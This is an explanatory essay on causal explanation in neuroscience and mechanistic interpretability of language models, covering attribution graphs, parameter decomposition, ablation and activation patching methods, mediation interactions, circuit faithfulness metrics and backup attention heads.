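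Rumana's main argument is that locating a trigger first can help researchers find the structuring cause. In a stop-signal task, people begin a response and have to cancel it when a signal appears. Brain scans linked the cancelling to the right inferior frontal gyrus, a region at the front of the brain. This finding directed attention to the region's connections, though it did not explain how a later command could overtake an earlier one. In 2004 Adam Aron and Russell Poldrack proposed that the stop command catches up with the response by taking a shorter route, the hyperdirect pathway. That route is a structuring cause, and researchers found it by first locating a trigger, so Rumana is sceptical of proposals to study criteria directly.

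The example supports her claim that location is a useful first step, but it began with a region that stood out on a scan. In the network with a hundred equal signals, no part stands out, so a search for the trigger would have no starting point. Mitchell raises the related concern that traditional experiments, which hold the context constant and record a few neurons, make those neurons look more specialised than they might if researchers could see the rest of the brain and varied the conditions.

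*Lost in translation*, a paper on neural causation, explains that a factor in a complex system may be an INUS condition rather than one of the few successive causes people naturally look for. An INUS condition is an insufficient but necessary part of a set of factors that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the result. For example, a spark cannot start a forest fire alone, but it can in combination with dry leaves and oxygen. That combination fails without the spark, though another with lightning in its place would also start a fire. When many such factors interact, an adequate explanation has to describe the whole "causal field", which the paper illustrates with an artificial neural network.

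### What "mechanism" should mean

Part of the disagreement is about what "mechanism" means. Ross and Bassett (2024), in *Causation in neuroscience*, distinguish several uses of the word that neuroscientists rarely keep apart. In the narrow use, a mechanism is a causal system of small physical parts that interact somewhat like the parts of a machine, such as an ion channel in a cell membrane, and must be described in great detail. In the broad use, almost any causal system is a mechanism, including a network of distant brain areas. Some scientists also apply the word to things that are not causes at all, such as the neural correlates of consciousness.

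The ambiguity of "mechanism" does practical harm because journals and funding agencies ask for mechanisms. Reviewers and authors argue over whether a paper offers "mechanistic insight" while meaning different things by the phrase. Readers may mistake a finding about large-scale networks for one about cells. Scientists who study large-scale patterns are tempted to stretch the word to cover their results because it has become "a status term" (Ross and Bassett, *What are mechanisms?*, 2024).

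Ross and Bassett recommend using "mechanism" narrowly. The term adds nothing to "cause" if it covers every causal system, and it misleads if it covers correlates. The narrow sense also leaves room for other kinds of causal system, such as pathways, cascades and circuits, which have their own features. Ross and Bassett do not think that small-scale detail always explains best, so a causal account can be a good explanation without describing a mechanism in their sense. Other philosophers prefer to broaden the term. In *Mechanistic Mayhem*, Hochstein argues that such disputes partly conflate separate questions about mechanisms, representations of mechanisms and mechanistic explanation.

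Whether Potter and Mitchell have gone "beyond mechanism" depends on how mechanism is defined. In the broad sense, the configuration of a brain's synapses is part of the mechanism. Their substantive claim holds under either definition, because activating some neurons does not explain why those neurons have the effect they do.

The same question arises for mechanistic interpretability, the branch of interpretability that looks for the causal mechanisms inside networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) defines a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised to produce or maintain a phenomenon, and allows mechanisms at many levels, none more real than the others. This definition is broader than the use of the term that Ross and Bassett recommend. An account of a language model in terms of abstract features would count as mechanistic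 under the broader definition but might not under Ross and Bassett's.

### Activations as triggers, weights as structure

Dretske, Tse, and Potter and Mitchell developed these ideas for animals, so applying them to language models is an inference. When a model reads "The managers", the plural noun sets off a chain of activations that makes "are" a more likely next word than "is". The activations are the triggers, and the weights are the structure that gives the activations this effect. Training arranged the weights, so training is the structuring cause in Dretske's stricter sense.

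The division between trigger and structure also appears in the arithmetic of some interpretability methods. Ordinary neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. A transcoder is a substitute for one layer of neurons. It has many more units, only a few of which are active at a time, and researchers train it to give the same output as the neurons from the same input. They call its units features, and many features respond to something a person can name. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* (2024) showed that circuits built from such features separate into terms that depend on the input and terms that do not. In the simplest case,

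contribution of A to B = (activation of A) × (fixed connection from A to B)

If feature A's activation is 2 and its connection to feature B is 1.5, A contributes 3 to B. On an input that leaves A inactive, A contributes 0, although the connection is still 1.5.

Potter and Mitchell refuse to treat a neuron's criteria as background largely because those criteria can change from moment to moment. This reason does not apply to a language model's weights, which are usually fixed while it answers, but it does apply to attention, which the model computes anew for each input. An attention head computes how much each position in the text should contribute to each later one. In "The manager near the windows", this determines whether the grammatical number of "manager" or of "windows" reaches the verb. Attention patterns are activations, but they set the conditions under which other activations have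 an effect, much as Tse's criteria do.

### Attribution graphs

Millière and Buckner point out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (2024) that even a complete mathematical description of a language model would not, on its own, explain what the model does in a specific context. A useful account of the whole system has to be shorter than a full description of the network and still show how the network's parts combine.

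In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) proposed a method for writing such accounts one prompt at a time. They trained a cross-layer transcoder on an 18-layer language model. Each transcoder feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the output of the neurons in that layer and all later ones. Replacing the neurons with the transcoder gives a replacement model. The largest replacement model had the same most likely next token as the original on about half of the test prompts.

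An imitation that is wrong half the time cannot explain a particular output, so the method makes a second, local replacement model for each prompt. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains that the full replacement model uses only the transcoder's reconstructions of the neurons' output. The local model adds back the reconstruction error, the gap between the reconstruction and the real output, so it keeps the neurons' original output exactly. It also holds the attention patterns, and the factors by which the network rescales its activations, at their values from the original run. The input to every feature is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier parts of the network.

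The attribution graph shows these sums. Its nodes are the input tokens, active features, candidate output tokens and errors, and each edge gives the direct contribution of one node to another. In an invented example, a feature for an upcoming singular verb receives 1.8 from a feature for singular nouns, 0.7 from the token "The" and 0.5 from error nodes, so a sixth of its total input of 3.0 is unexplained. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the method cannot trace what produced them. A complete graph is too large to read, so researchers remove the nodes and edges that matter least to the output and group the remaining features by hand.

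They then test the graph by intervening on the original model, for example by suppressing a group of features and checking whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. According to its PyPI page, the open-source package *circuit-tracer* computes the graph and also lets users set a feature to any value and watch the output, so it provides both an explanation of the output and a way to change it.

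Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas and graphed how it produced its answer. The graph had one route from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin", and a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The swap shows that changing the Texas features can change the answer, but it would not, by itself, have revealed the direct route, which also contributes to the ordinary answer.

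Anthropic's researchers reported in 2025 that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases captured only a small part of the model's mechanisms. Much of the rest is error, which researchers measure with two scores. The replacement score is the share of influence between the input and the output that travels through features without passing through an error node. The completeness score, which is more lenient, is the share of the nodes' inputs, weighted by each node's importance, that comes from features or tokens. *Circuit-tracer* and similar tools have extended the method to open models, and *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* applied it to short factual prompts on Gemma 2 2B. Its reduced graphs for two circuits averaged 0.53 for replacement and 0.83 for completeness, so by the stricter score nearly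 half of the influence passed through at least one unexplained step. Researchers at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have also collaborated on replications and extensions, published on the interpretability platform Neuronpedia.

Freezing the attention patterns also leaves out part of the explanation. The graph shows that the grammatical number of "manager" reached the verb's position, but not why the model attended to "manager" from there. Attention is the part of a transformer that most resembles Tse's criteria, so Potter and Mitchell's complaint about neuroscience applies fairly directly to the original method. Anthropic researchers extended the method in mid-2025 by breaking down the attention score between two positions into contributions from pairs of features, one at each position. A transcoder might also compute the neurons' output differently from the neurons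 themselves, since it is trained to match that output. Interventions on the original model guard against this, but only for the features that someone tests.

### Taking the weights apart

An attribution graph describes one run of the model, and the next prompt needs a new graph. An account of the system itself would have to describe the weights. In January 2025 Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues proposed a way of doing this in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They treat all the weights of a network as one long list of numbers and look for several lists of the same length that add up to it:

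weights = P1 + P2 + ... + Pn

Countless sets of lists would do this, so the method adds two requirements. Few of the parts should be necessary for any one input, and each part should be as simple as possible. The reasoning is that a network learns many mechanisms but uses only some at a time, so a split that needs few simple parts per input should separate the mechanisms. The method recovered the known mechanisms of small artificial networks. It required a lot of computation, because every part is as long as the full list of weights, and its results depended heavily on its settings.

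Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey addressed these problems in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (June 2025). They split each layer's weights into much smaller parts, each of which responds to one direction in its input and writes one direction to its output. A small auxiliary network estimates how important each part is for a given input, on a scale from 0 to 1. During training, the procedure multiplies each part by a random number between its estimated importance and 1, and penalises any change in the original network's output. An estimate of 0 is therefore correct only if shrinking or removing the part leaves the output unchanged, whatever happens to the other unimportant parts at the same time.

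The decomposition thus includes an intervention. In Dretske's terms, each part is a piece of structure, and its importance score indicates whether the model uses it on a given input. After "The managers", a part that connects the plural signal to plural verbs should score close to 1, and a part that handles French spelling should score close to 0.

The first tests again used small networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew. In November 2025 Christensen and Riggs adapted the method to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. They recovered the expected two-step circuit in a toy model that continues repeated patterns, and in GPT-2 Small they located parts that correspond to concepts such as golf and basketball. Finding these few meaningful parts is encouraging, but it is far from explaining how GPT-2 Small works as a whole.

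### How much can an account leave out?

Both methods give accounts that are complete in a way that proves little. A local replacement model gives exactly the original output on its prompt, however poor its features are, because the error nodes make up the difference. The parts of a decomposed network add up to the original weights, as would the parts of an arbitrary split. Better evidence is how well the account performs without its error terms and whether it correctly predicts the results of interventions that were not used to build it.

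Williams and colleagues doubt that any network has a single correct decomposition. They would judge a decomposition by how well it helps researchers understand, predict and intervene, and they expect the best choice to vary with whether a researcher wants to control outputs, understand generalisation or detect deception. This is a persuasive way to choose among accounts that all predict correctly, but a researcher's purpose cannot justify an account whose predictions fail.

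What an account may omit depends partly on its purpose. An account of why the model prefers "is" to "are" can leave out everything that has no effect on D and still be complete for that question. Researchers go further when they prune nodes with small effects from attribution graphs, and many small effects can add up. In the network with a hundred equal signals, dropping half of them as individually negligible would reduce D from 3 to 1.5, and the odds in favour of "is" from about 20:1 to about 4.5:1.

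The same network also has a short account that loses nothing. Let M be the average of the hundred signals, so that

D := −3M

This equation is as short as the one for the original toy model and gives the right value of D for every possible setting of the signals. Interpretability researchers call a simple model a causal abstraction of a network when interventions on the two match in this way. M is a single variable in the account, but to intervene on it an experimenter would have to change many of the hundred signals together.

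## What does changing one component show?

Most experiments change one component, often a single attention head or layer, and report one number as its effect on the output. That number depends on what the experimenter replaces the component's usual activation with, how they measure the output and which prompts they use. Experiments that differ in any of these choices measure different quantities, even on the same network.

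### What to put in a component's place

Ablation removes a component's contribution, but the experimenter still has to put some value where the activation was. Suppose that a component has activation a and that the output is 2a. On one prompt a is 4, so the output is 8. Across a large set of prompts a averages 3.8, and on one particular other prompt it is 3. Zero ablation replaces the activation with 0, mean ablation replaces it with the average, and resample ablation replaces it with the activation from another prompt. The effect is the drop in the output:

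zero ablation: 8 − 2 × 0 = 8

mean ablation: 8 − 2 × 3.8 = 0.4

resample ablation: 8 − 2 × 3 = 2

All three numbers are correct. The component supplies the whole output, but it supplies nearly as much on an average prompt, so little of the output is specific to this prompt. In Waters's terms, mean and resample ablation identify actual difference makers. If a component does the same essential job on every prompt, ablating it by either method has no effect, though the model might write nonsense without it.

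An activation of zero has no special meaning for a network, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Suppose the component's activation were b = a + 10 and the next layer computed 2b − 20. The output would be unchanged on every prompt, and mean ablation would still give 0.4. Zero ablation would give 28, because setting b to 0 makes the output −20.

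Zero ablation can also put the later layers into a state that never occurred in training, and the resulting damage may have little to do with what the component normally does. Mean ablation reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. In the toy model of agreement, the mean of S over equal numbers of singular and plural nouns is 0, a value that no noun produces. After "The manager", mean ablation of S moves D from 3 to 0, while resampling from a plural prompt moves it to −3, twice as far.

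Resample ablation uses only activations that the network really computes, but it does not detect the effect of whatever the two prompts have in common. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses mean ablation partly for this reason. In early experiments for that paper, activation patching made good scores easier to reach but gave less complete circuits.

### Patching in both directions

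Activation patching is resample ablation with a carefully chosen second prompt. For verb agreement it goes as follows.

1. Choose two prompts that differ in the respect of interest, such as "The manager" and "The managers".
2. Run the model on both and save the activations.
3. Run it again on one of the prompts, replacing one component's activation with the one saved from the other prompt.
4. Compare D with its value in the run without the replacement.
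5. Repeat for each component of interest.

Researchers call the prompt that produces the behaviour the clean prompt (here "The manager", after which the model prefers "is") and the other the corrupted prompt. In noising, they insert an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run and see whether the behaviour breaks. In denoising, they insert an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run and see whether the behaviour returns. In the toy model, everything passes through S, so swapping S fully reverses D in both cases.

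Noising tests whether an activation was necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it was sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda use an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" to show how much the results can differ. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination. The corrupted prompts are random words. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and the representations of both words are all necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because the neuron's clean activation already contains the result of the earlier steps. A researcher who ran only the denoising experiment could identify the neuron as the place where the model completes the phrase and miss the head.

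### What the prompts and the metric leave out

A patching experiment can find only the components that process the difference between its two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest several prompts that could be paired with one about the Colosseum's location. Pairing it with the same sentence in Italian would locate the parts of the model that track the language, and pairing it with a sentence about the Louvre would locate the parts that handle the landmark.

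The same is true of "The manager". Pairing it with "The managers" shows which components respond to number. Pairing it with "The singer" should show no effect for those components, because the number is the same. Neither pair would reveal a component that detects that a verb could come next, since its activation would be much the same on all three prompts. A researcher could look for such a component by pairing "The manager" with "The manager's", after which a noun is more likely. But D would be the wrong metric, because a component that raises the logits of "is" and "are" equally leaves D unchanged.

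*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two ways of making the corrupted prompt. One replaces the key words with similar words, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". The other keeps the words and adds random noise to the numbers that represent them. In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, the effect of restoring neuron activations peaked clearly around layer 16 when noise was used, which made the recall of facts look concentrated there. Replacing the words almost flattened the peak. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the network into unfamiliar states, and offer tentative evidence that it disrupts the attention heads' normal behaviour. They do not dismiss the results obtained with noise, and on some arithmetic tasks word replacement gave the sharper peaks.

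The choice of metric can change how components rank, even on the same prompts. Suppose a component adds 2 to D, and we measure the share of "is" in the combined probability of "is" and "are". If D rises from 3 to 5, the share rises from 95.3 to 99.3 per cent, a gain of 4 percentage points. If D rises from −1 to 1, the share rises from 26.9 to 73.1 per cent, a gain of 46 points. A metric that records only which of the two words is more likely would show no change in the first case and a switch from "are" to "is" in the second.

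Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, but it can mislead too. Researchers often express a denoising result as the share of the gap between the two runs that the patch closes:

(D patched − D corrupted) / (D clean − D corrupted)

If D is 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run, a patch that only damages the model until it has no preference between "is" and "are" brings D to 0 and scores 0.5. The patch then appears to have restored half the behaviour. Checking the two logits separately can expose the mistake.

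### Total, direct and indirect effects

In the toy model, the noun affects the verb only through S, but in a real network it acts through many components at once. Mediation analysis, a branch of statistics, studies how much of an input's effect passes through a given mediator. Let X be an input that changes from 0 to 1, M a mediator and Y the output.

M := 2X

Y := X + 3M + XM

The table gives Y for each combination of X and M, including the two that occur only when an experimenter intervenes.

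| | M = 0 | M = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0 | 6 |
| X = 1 | 1 | 9 |

The total effect is the change in Y when X changes and M changes in response. Y goes from 0 to 9, so the total effect is 9. The direct effect is the change in Y when X goes from 0 to 1 while the experimenter holds M at 0, its value when X is 0. Y goes from 0 to 1, so the direct effect is 1. The indirect effect is the change in Y when M goes from 0 to 2 while X stays fixed. It is 6 when X is 0 and 8 when X is 1.

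The indirect effect has two values because of the term XM. Each unit of M adds 3 + X to the output, so M matters more when X is 1. The additional 2 is the interaction, which appears only when X and M change together:

total effect (9) = direct effect (1) + effect of M alone (6) + interaction (2)

The equations do not determine whether the interaction should be credited to M or to the direct route. A researcher who reports 8 as the effect of M has included the interaction. One who reports 6 has left it out, and could include it in the direct effect instead by holding M at 2, which makes the direct effect 3.

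Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the same sum holds for a single component of a transformer. If the run with X = 1 is the clean one, denoising measures the 6 and noising measures the 8. Judea Pearl's definition of the "natural indirect effect" gives 6 here, while the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele uses the same name for the 8.

Interactions can arise for any component of a transformer, because the running list carries earlier results past the component as well as through it. Later layers respond non-linearly to the sum of the earlier results and the component's output, so the component's effect can depend on what else is in the list. The interaction is small when the prompts are nearly alike, because neither the component's output nor the rest of the list changes much. It disappears when the later layers respond linearly.

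Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured how often this matters by ranking attention heads once by noising and once by denoising. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two orders were identical. The correlation was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, 0.603 for a test of gender bias, and 0.509 for indirect object identification, in which a model reads a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom arrived, Anna handed a book to" and should continue with "Tom". The corrupted sentences in that last test contained three different names. In GPT-2 Medium, the correlation for the same task was 0.15. Subject-verb agreement, as in "The manager" and "The managers", is thus an unusually easy case, and judging patching by it alone would make the method seem more clear-cut than it is.

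One head in GPT-2 Small that copies the right name to the output ranked first of 144 heads under denoising, where inserting its clean activation into the corrupted run raised the logit difference between the two names by 2.575. It ranked twelfth under noising, where replacing its activation in the clean run lowered the difference by only 0.294. Nine heads that help to detect a repeated name all ranked in the top 26 under noising, but only one did under denoising. Their signal is useful only when the rest of the run contains a repeated name, and the corrupted sentences had none.

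The effect of a group of heads also depends on the rest of the network. Earlier researchers had found a circuit of 26 heads for this task. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablated all 26, the logit difference fell by 4.75 on average. When they ablated all 144 heads in the model, it fell by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit helped with the task while the circuit was intact, adding 1.44 to the logit difference, but hurt once it was gone, subtracting 1.08.

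Vaidvanathan and colleagues propose studying interactions rather than trying to eliminate them, because the sign and size of the interactions distinguished this circuit's heads by function. However, researchers already understood the parts of this circuit, and the method may be less informative for circuits they do not understand. No one can measure every interaction either, because GPT-2 Small has 10,296 pairs of heads and the number of possible groups doubles with each additional head.

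### How far circuit scores move

Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it. The faithfulness score is the share of the full model's logit difference that remains. The original score for the 26-head circuit was 87 per cent, which suggests that the circuit produces most of the behaviour being studied.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, recomputed this score with other reasonable methods. They list six choices in an ablation, including the replacement value, the positions in the text and whether to cut whole heads or single connections. No two of seven earlier studies had made all six choices the same way. Some combinations gave scores above 100 per cent, and others gave scores below 0, meaning that the circuit favoured the wrong name. The combination closest to the original hypothesis cut single connections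 at specific positions, and its median score was well over 100 per cent.

The score even depended on whether averaging came before or after dividing the circuit's result by the full model's. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 1 and 9 on two prompts, and the circuit has 2 and 7. The averages are 5 and 4.5, which gives a score of 90 per cent. Scoring each prompt first gives 200 and 78 per cent, which average to 139 per cent. Miller and colleagues found such differences in real data, as well as single prompts that scored tens of thousands of per cent. A circuit can therefore have a good average score even if it matches the full model on few individual prompts.

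Miller and colleagues tested whether only some of these methods find the true circuit, using tiny transformers compiled from programs so that the algorithm was known in advance. One of them computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". A connection inside it carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Resampling therefore changes nothing, so the connection seems unnecessary, while zero ablation removes the position information and breaks the program. Three automated search methods had failed to recover the answer key that earlier researchers had drawn up using zero ablation, but all three fully recovered the key based on resampling. Knowing the whole program did not settle which connections belong to the circuit, because that depends on whether keeping track of positions is part of the task.

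Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts and measure how much circuits vary when the method stays the same. They computed exact effects for single connections in GPT-2 Small and found that a connection's effect typically varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average. Most researchers use fast approximations because exact calculation is slow, and with one of these the variation often exceeded the average. Méloux and colleagues then drew 100 new samples from the same set of prompts and searched for a circuit in each. On average, two such circuits shared 56 per cent of the connections that appeared in either. They tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if this overlap is above 80 per cent.

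Their results for subject-verb agreement show why stability alone is not enough. In a small Llama model, the circuits found with different settings overlapped more for agreement than for the other tasks, yet they gave a different answer from the full model on about three quarters of the prompts. *Certified Circuits* (2026) goes further on stability by certifying which components would stay in or out of a circuit if someone edited the prompt set within a stated limit. The method abstains on the rest. The certificate guarantees that the search would make the same choice about the certified components after such edits, but it doesn't guarantee that the choice is right.

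Not every conclusion depends on the type of ablation. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied circuits of heads and neuron layers for six tasks in five models, and reached the same conclusions with zero ablation and mean ablation. The choice of comparison did affect their conclusions. Ablating a task's circuit usually did more damage than ablating a random set of components of the same size and type, which seems to show that the circuit matters for the task. But ablating the circuit for a different task did about as much damage. The average difference in accuracy between ablating the two circuits was 0.7 percentage points with one search method and 5.4 with another.

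Many studies compare circuits only with random sets of components. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), for example, all 75 circuits beat 100 random sets of connections of equal size. This is a real result, but random sets are easy to beat because most components do little on any task. To call a circuit the cause of one behaviour, researchers need to distinguish it from parts that the model needs for nearly everything, as Li and Subramani's comparison does.

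### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Association is the weakest of the three levels on Pearl's ladder because it cannot distinguish S from R, the copy of the noun's number that the network never uses. Intervention and counterfactuals can both distinguish them, but they give different results for S.

At the level of intervention, a researcher sets S to a value and averages the result over a set of prompts. Suppose half the prompts have singular subjects and half have plural ones. Without intervention, D averages 0. After do(S = 1), it averages −3, so the average effect is −3.

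The counterfactual level concerns what would have happened in a particular case. Given "The manager", the model preferred "is". If S had been 1, D would have been −3 instead of 3, a change of −6. For a plural prompt, the change would have been 0. The average effect over the set of prompts is therefore −3, although the effect on each individual prompt is either −6 or 0.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers to find out how often researchers claim more than their level of evidence supports. They judged that readers could take roughly half of them as stronger than the evidence. The estimate is rough because they inferred the strength of a claim from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely. They attribute the mismatch to the field's immature vocabulary and do not suggest that the findings are unreliable.

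Their remedy is for researchers to state the estimand (the exact quantity that would answer the question), the class of interventions used to measure it, and the equivalence class (all the hypotheses that the evidence cannot tell apart).

For the agreement example, the estimand could be the average change in D when a researcher replaces one head's output on a singular prompt with its output on the matching plural prompt. Every prompt is "The" plus a noun, and this swap is the only intervention allowed. If the average change is −4, several hypotheses would fit. The head may carry the noun's grammatical number, or it may respond to the final "s" or to the idea of more than one thing. All three change together between "The manager" and "The managers", so no number of such pairs would separate them, but other nouns would. "Police" is plural without an "s", "news" is singular with one, and "scissors"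 takes a plural verb even when there is only one pair.

Joshi and colleagues illustrate the general point with two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. They look and weigh the same, but a magnet shows the difference. What a researcher can learn about a model is similarly limited by the interventions and prompts available. As with refusal, a successful swap does not show that this head is uniquely responsible for number, since another set of components might work as well.

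### Do useful results need guarantees?

Many interpretability researchers would reply that their methods already work. Joshi and colleagues discuss this objection and give strong examples. Concepts extracted from a chess program have improved the play of grandmasters, steering can make a model refuse requests, and simple classifiers trained on activations can predict whether a text is positive or negative. Supporters of pragmatic interpretability add that researchers should judge a method by its success on well-chosen test tasks. On this view, researchers can use a direction without first proving that it uniquely corresponds to refusal.

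Joshi and colleagues answer that a method's success on a test does not show where it will stop working. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that fail when someone rephrases the question, steering that goes wrong on unfamiliar inputs, and classifiers that stop working on new kinds of text. In their view, a test task is informative only if it rules out internal explanations that would pass the test but fail at the real goal. They accept that methods without guarantees may be good enough for exploration, but they think developers have to know why a method works and when it will fail if safety is at stake.

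This reply is convincing for anyone who intends to rely on a method beyond the cases already tried, but less convincing as a reason to wait for guarantees. Researchers found the failures on that list without guarantees, by testing the methods on new inputs. The guarantees also rest on assumptions, for example that the concepts in the data vary separately, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that whether such assumptions hold in deployment is an open practical question. Checking these assumptions may be as hard as testing the method directly.

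Most of what they ask for is much easier to provide than a guarantee. A researcher can report that swapping one head's output changed D by −4 on average over 500 pairs of prompts, give the spread across those pairs, and add that the experiment did not separate the effect of grammatical number from that of a final "s". None of this proves uniqueness, but the researcher can include it with the first results.

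## What if several components would each have been enough?

Swapping one head's output between "The manager" and "The managers" may leave the logit difference D unchanged even though the head has a part in choosing the verb. This can happen when a second head carries the same signal and the network needs only one of them. Mueller argues that interpretability researchers systematically miss such causes because they usually change one component at a time and look for a change in the output.

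The standard example comes from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a glass bottle. If both rocks hit it at the same moment and either alone would have shattered it, the shattering is overdetermined. Neither throw passes Lewis's test of counterfactual dependence, since the bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown. In a case of preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle stood. Suzy plainly broke the bottle, yet her throw also fails Lewis's test, because Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later.

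In both stories, the bottle still breaks if one throw is taken away, so we can't tell the stories apart from the outcome alone. They differ in whether Billy's rock hit the bottle. In a network, a researcher therefore has to check what the second component does while the first is working, and whether the second component's contribution reaches the output.

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman 2025) makes a similar point with a house that burns down because of a grease fire and a lightning strike at the same time. A component may likewise have played a causal role even if ablating it changes nothing. Yetman's remedy is to run the model on the same input many times and remove a different component each time, which can't be done with the fire. But if removing either of two heads alone changes nothing, each may have been enough on its own, or neither may matter at all, and only a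 run without both can show which.

### An OR gate and an AND gate

The neuron in Tse's example of criterial causation has two inputs, A and B. It is an OR gate when its threshold is 0.5, because one active input is enough, and an AND gate when its threshold is 1.5, because it needs both. Suppose both inputs are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and a researcher patches only A.

| Run | A | B | OR gate | AND gate |
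|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, with A noised | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with A denoised | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Noising A switches off the AND gate but not the OR gate, which B keeps on. Denoising A switches on the OR gate but not the AND gate, which still lacks B. A researcher who used only noising would therefore find both inputs of the AND gate and miss both inputs of the OR gate, while one who used only denoising would get the opposite result.

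Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe whole circuits in terms of AND and OR gates and add a third gate, the ADDER, whose output is the sum of its inputs. Noising one of an ADDER's two inputs lowers the output from 2 to 1, and denoising one raises it from 0 to 1, so both procedures detect the connection. They therefore assign a connection found only by noising to an AND gate, one found only by denoising to an OR gate, and one found by both to an ADDER. This sorting fails if one search is stricter than the other, because an ADDER connection found only by the looser search will be mistaken for part of an AND or OR gate.

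Most circuit searches use noising. Some estimate each connection's effect from the slope of the output, and Chen and colleagues show that these find no part of an OR gate, since a small change to A does nothing while B is on. Searches that remove connections one after another find part of it. If they test A first, they remove it because the output doesn't change, then keep B because the gate now depends on it. If they test B first, they keep A instead. This may be one reason why Méloux and colleagues found such different circuits when they resampled their prompts, though ordinary sampling error would also make circuits vary.

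If A and B are the inputs to an OR gate, a circuit that includes only B can still get a perfect faithfulness score, because B alone is enough to fire the gate. Researchers who also want the smallest possible circuit have a reason to leave A out. The omission shows up only in a completeness test, in which they ablate the circuit and check whether the behaviour disappears. In this case the behaviour survives because A still fires the gate.

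Preemption is harder to detect. Let U be a signal that would set off a backup B, and let A be a primary component that holds B back:

B := U × (1 − A)

O := max(A, B)

In the clean run A and U are both 1, so B is 0 and the output O is 1. In the corrupted run all four are 0. Noising A turns on the backup, B, so O stays at 1. Denoising A switches the output on, which reveals A. No experiment on B alone reveals B, because B is 0 in both runs and swapping its value from one run into the other changes nothing. Mueller writes that simple ablation would reveal the primary component and miss the backup. That is true if the backup makes up for only part of the loss, or if the researcher measures what A itself adds to the logits. With a perfect backup, ablating A has no visible effect on the output either.

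### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Researchers found apparent cases of preemption in language models early on. Wang and colleagues described a circuit of 26 heads with which GPT-2 Small picks the right name at the end of a sentence. When they ablated the heads that copy this name to the output, other heads, which they named backup name movers, took over much of the copying. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues reported a similar effect for whole layers. When they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. It occurred even in models trained without dropout, a technique that encourages redundancy by switching off random units during training.

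*Conditional Co-Ablation* (July 2026) measures how well single ablations reveal such backups in GPT-2 Small, which has 144 attention heads, including three primary name movers and eight documented backups. It ranks the 141 heads other than the primary ones in two ways, by the effect of ablating each head in the intact model and by how much that effect grows once the primary heads are ablated. Each ranking's score is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup, so guessing gives 0.5. The single-ablation ranking scored 0.60 and the conditional ranking 0.94. The improvement is large, but the test is partly circular, because Wang and colleagues had also identified the backups by ablating the primary heads first.

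Researchers now dispute whether these heads are really backups. Rushing and Nanda had earlier concluded that such self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) proposes one. It argues that the components that seem to step in were already active, opposing the signal that the experimenter removed, and that their opposition stops once the signal is gone.

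They tested this on four open models with seven to nine billion weights, which had to judge whether factual statements were true. In each model one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. An ordinary ablation compares two situations, with and without the core's signal. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal by degrees. At a dose of 1 the core has its normal activation, at −1 it has the activation from the opposite statement, and at 0 it is halfway between. They then measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the correct verdict, and fitted a straight line:

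contribution = baseline + slope × dose

A unit with a baseline of 1 and a slope of −3 contributes −2 in the normal run, which works against the correct verdict. It contributes 1 at a dose of 0 and 4 at a dose of −1. The intermediate doses show that its contribution rises steadily as the dose falls. Someone who compared only the normal run with a full swap would see a unit that suddenly became helpful.

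The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 units, and it was negative for 52 of these, which makes them counterweights to the core. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at doses in between, with a median error of 9 per cent of each unit's range. In GPT-2 Small's name circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed a line, and all seven were counterweights.

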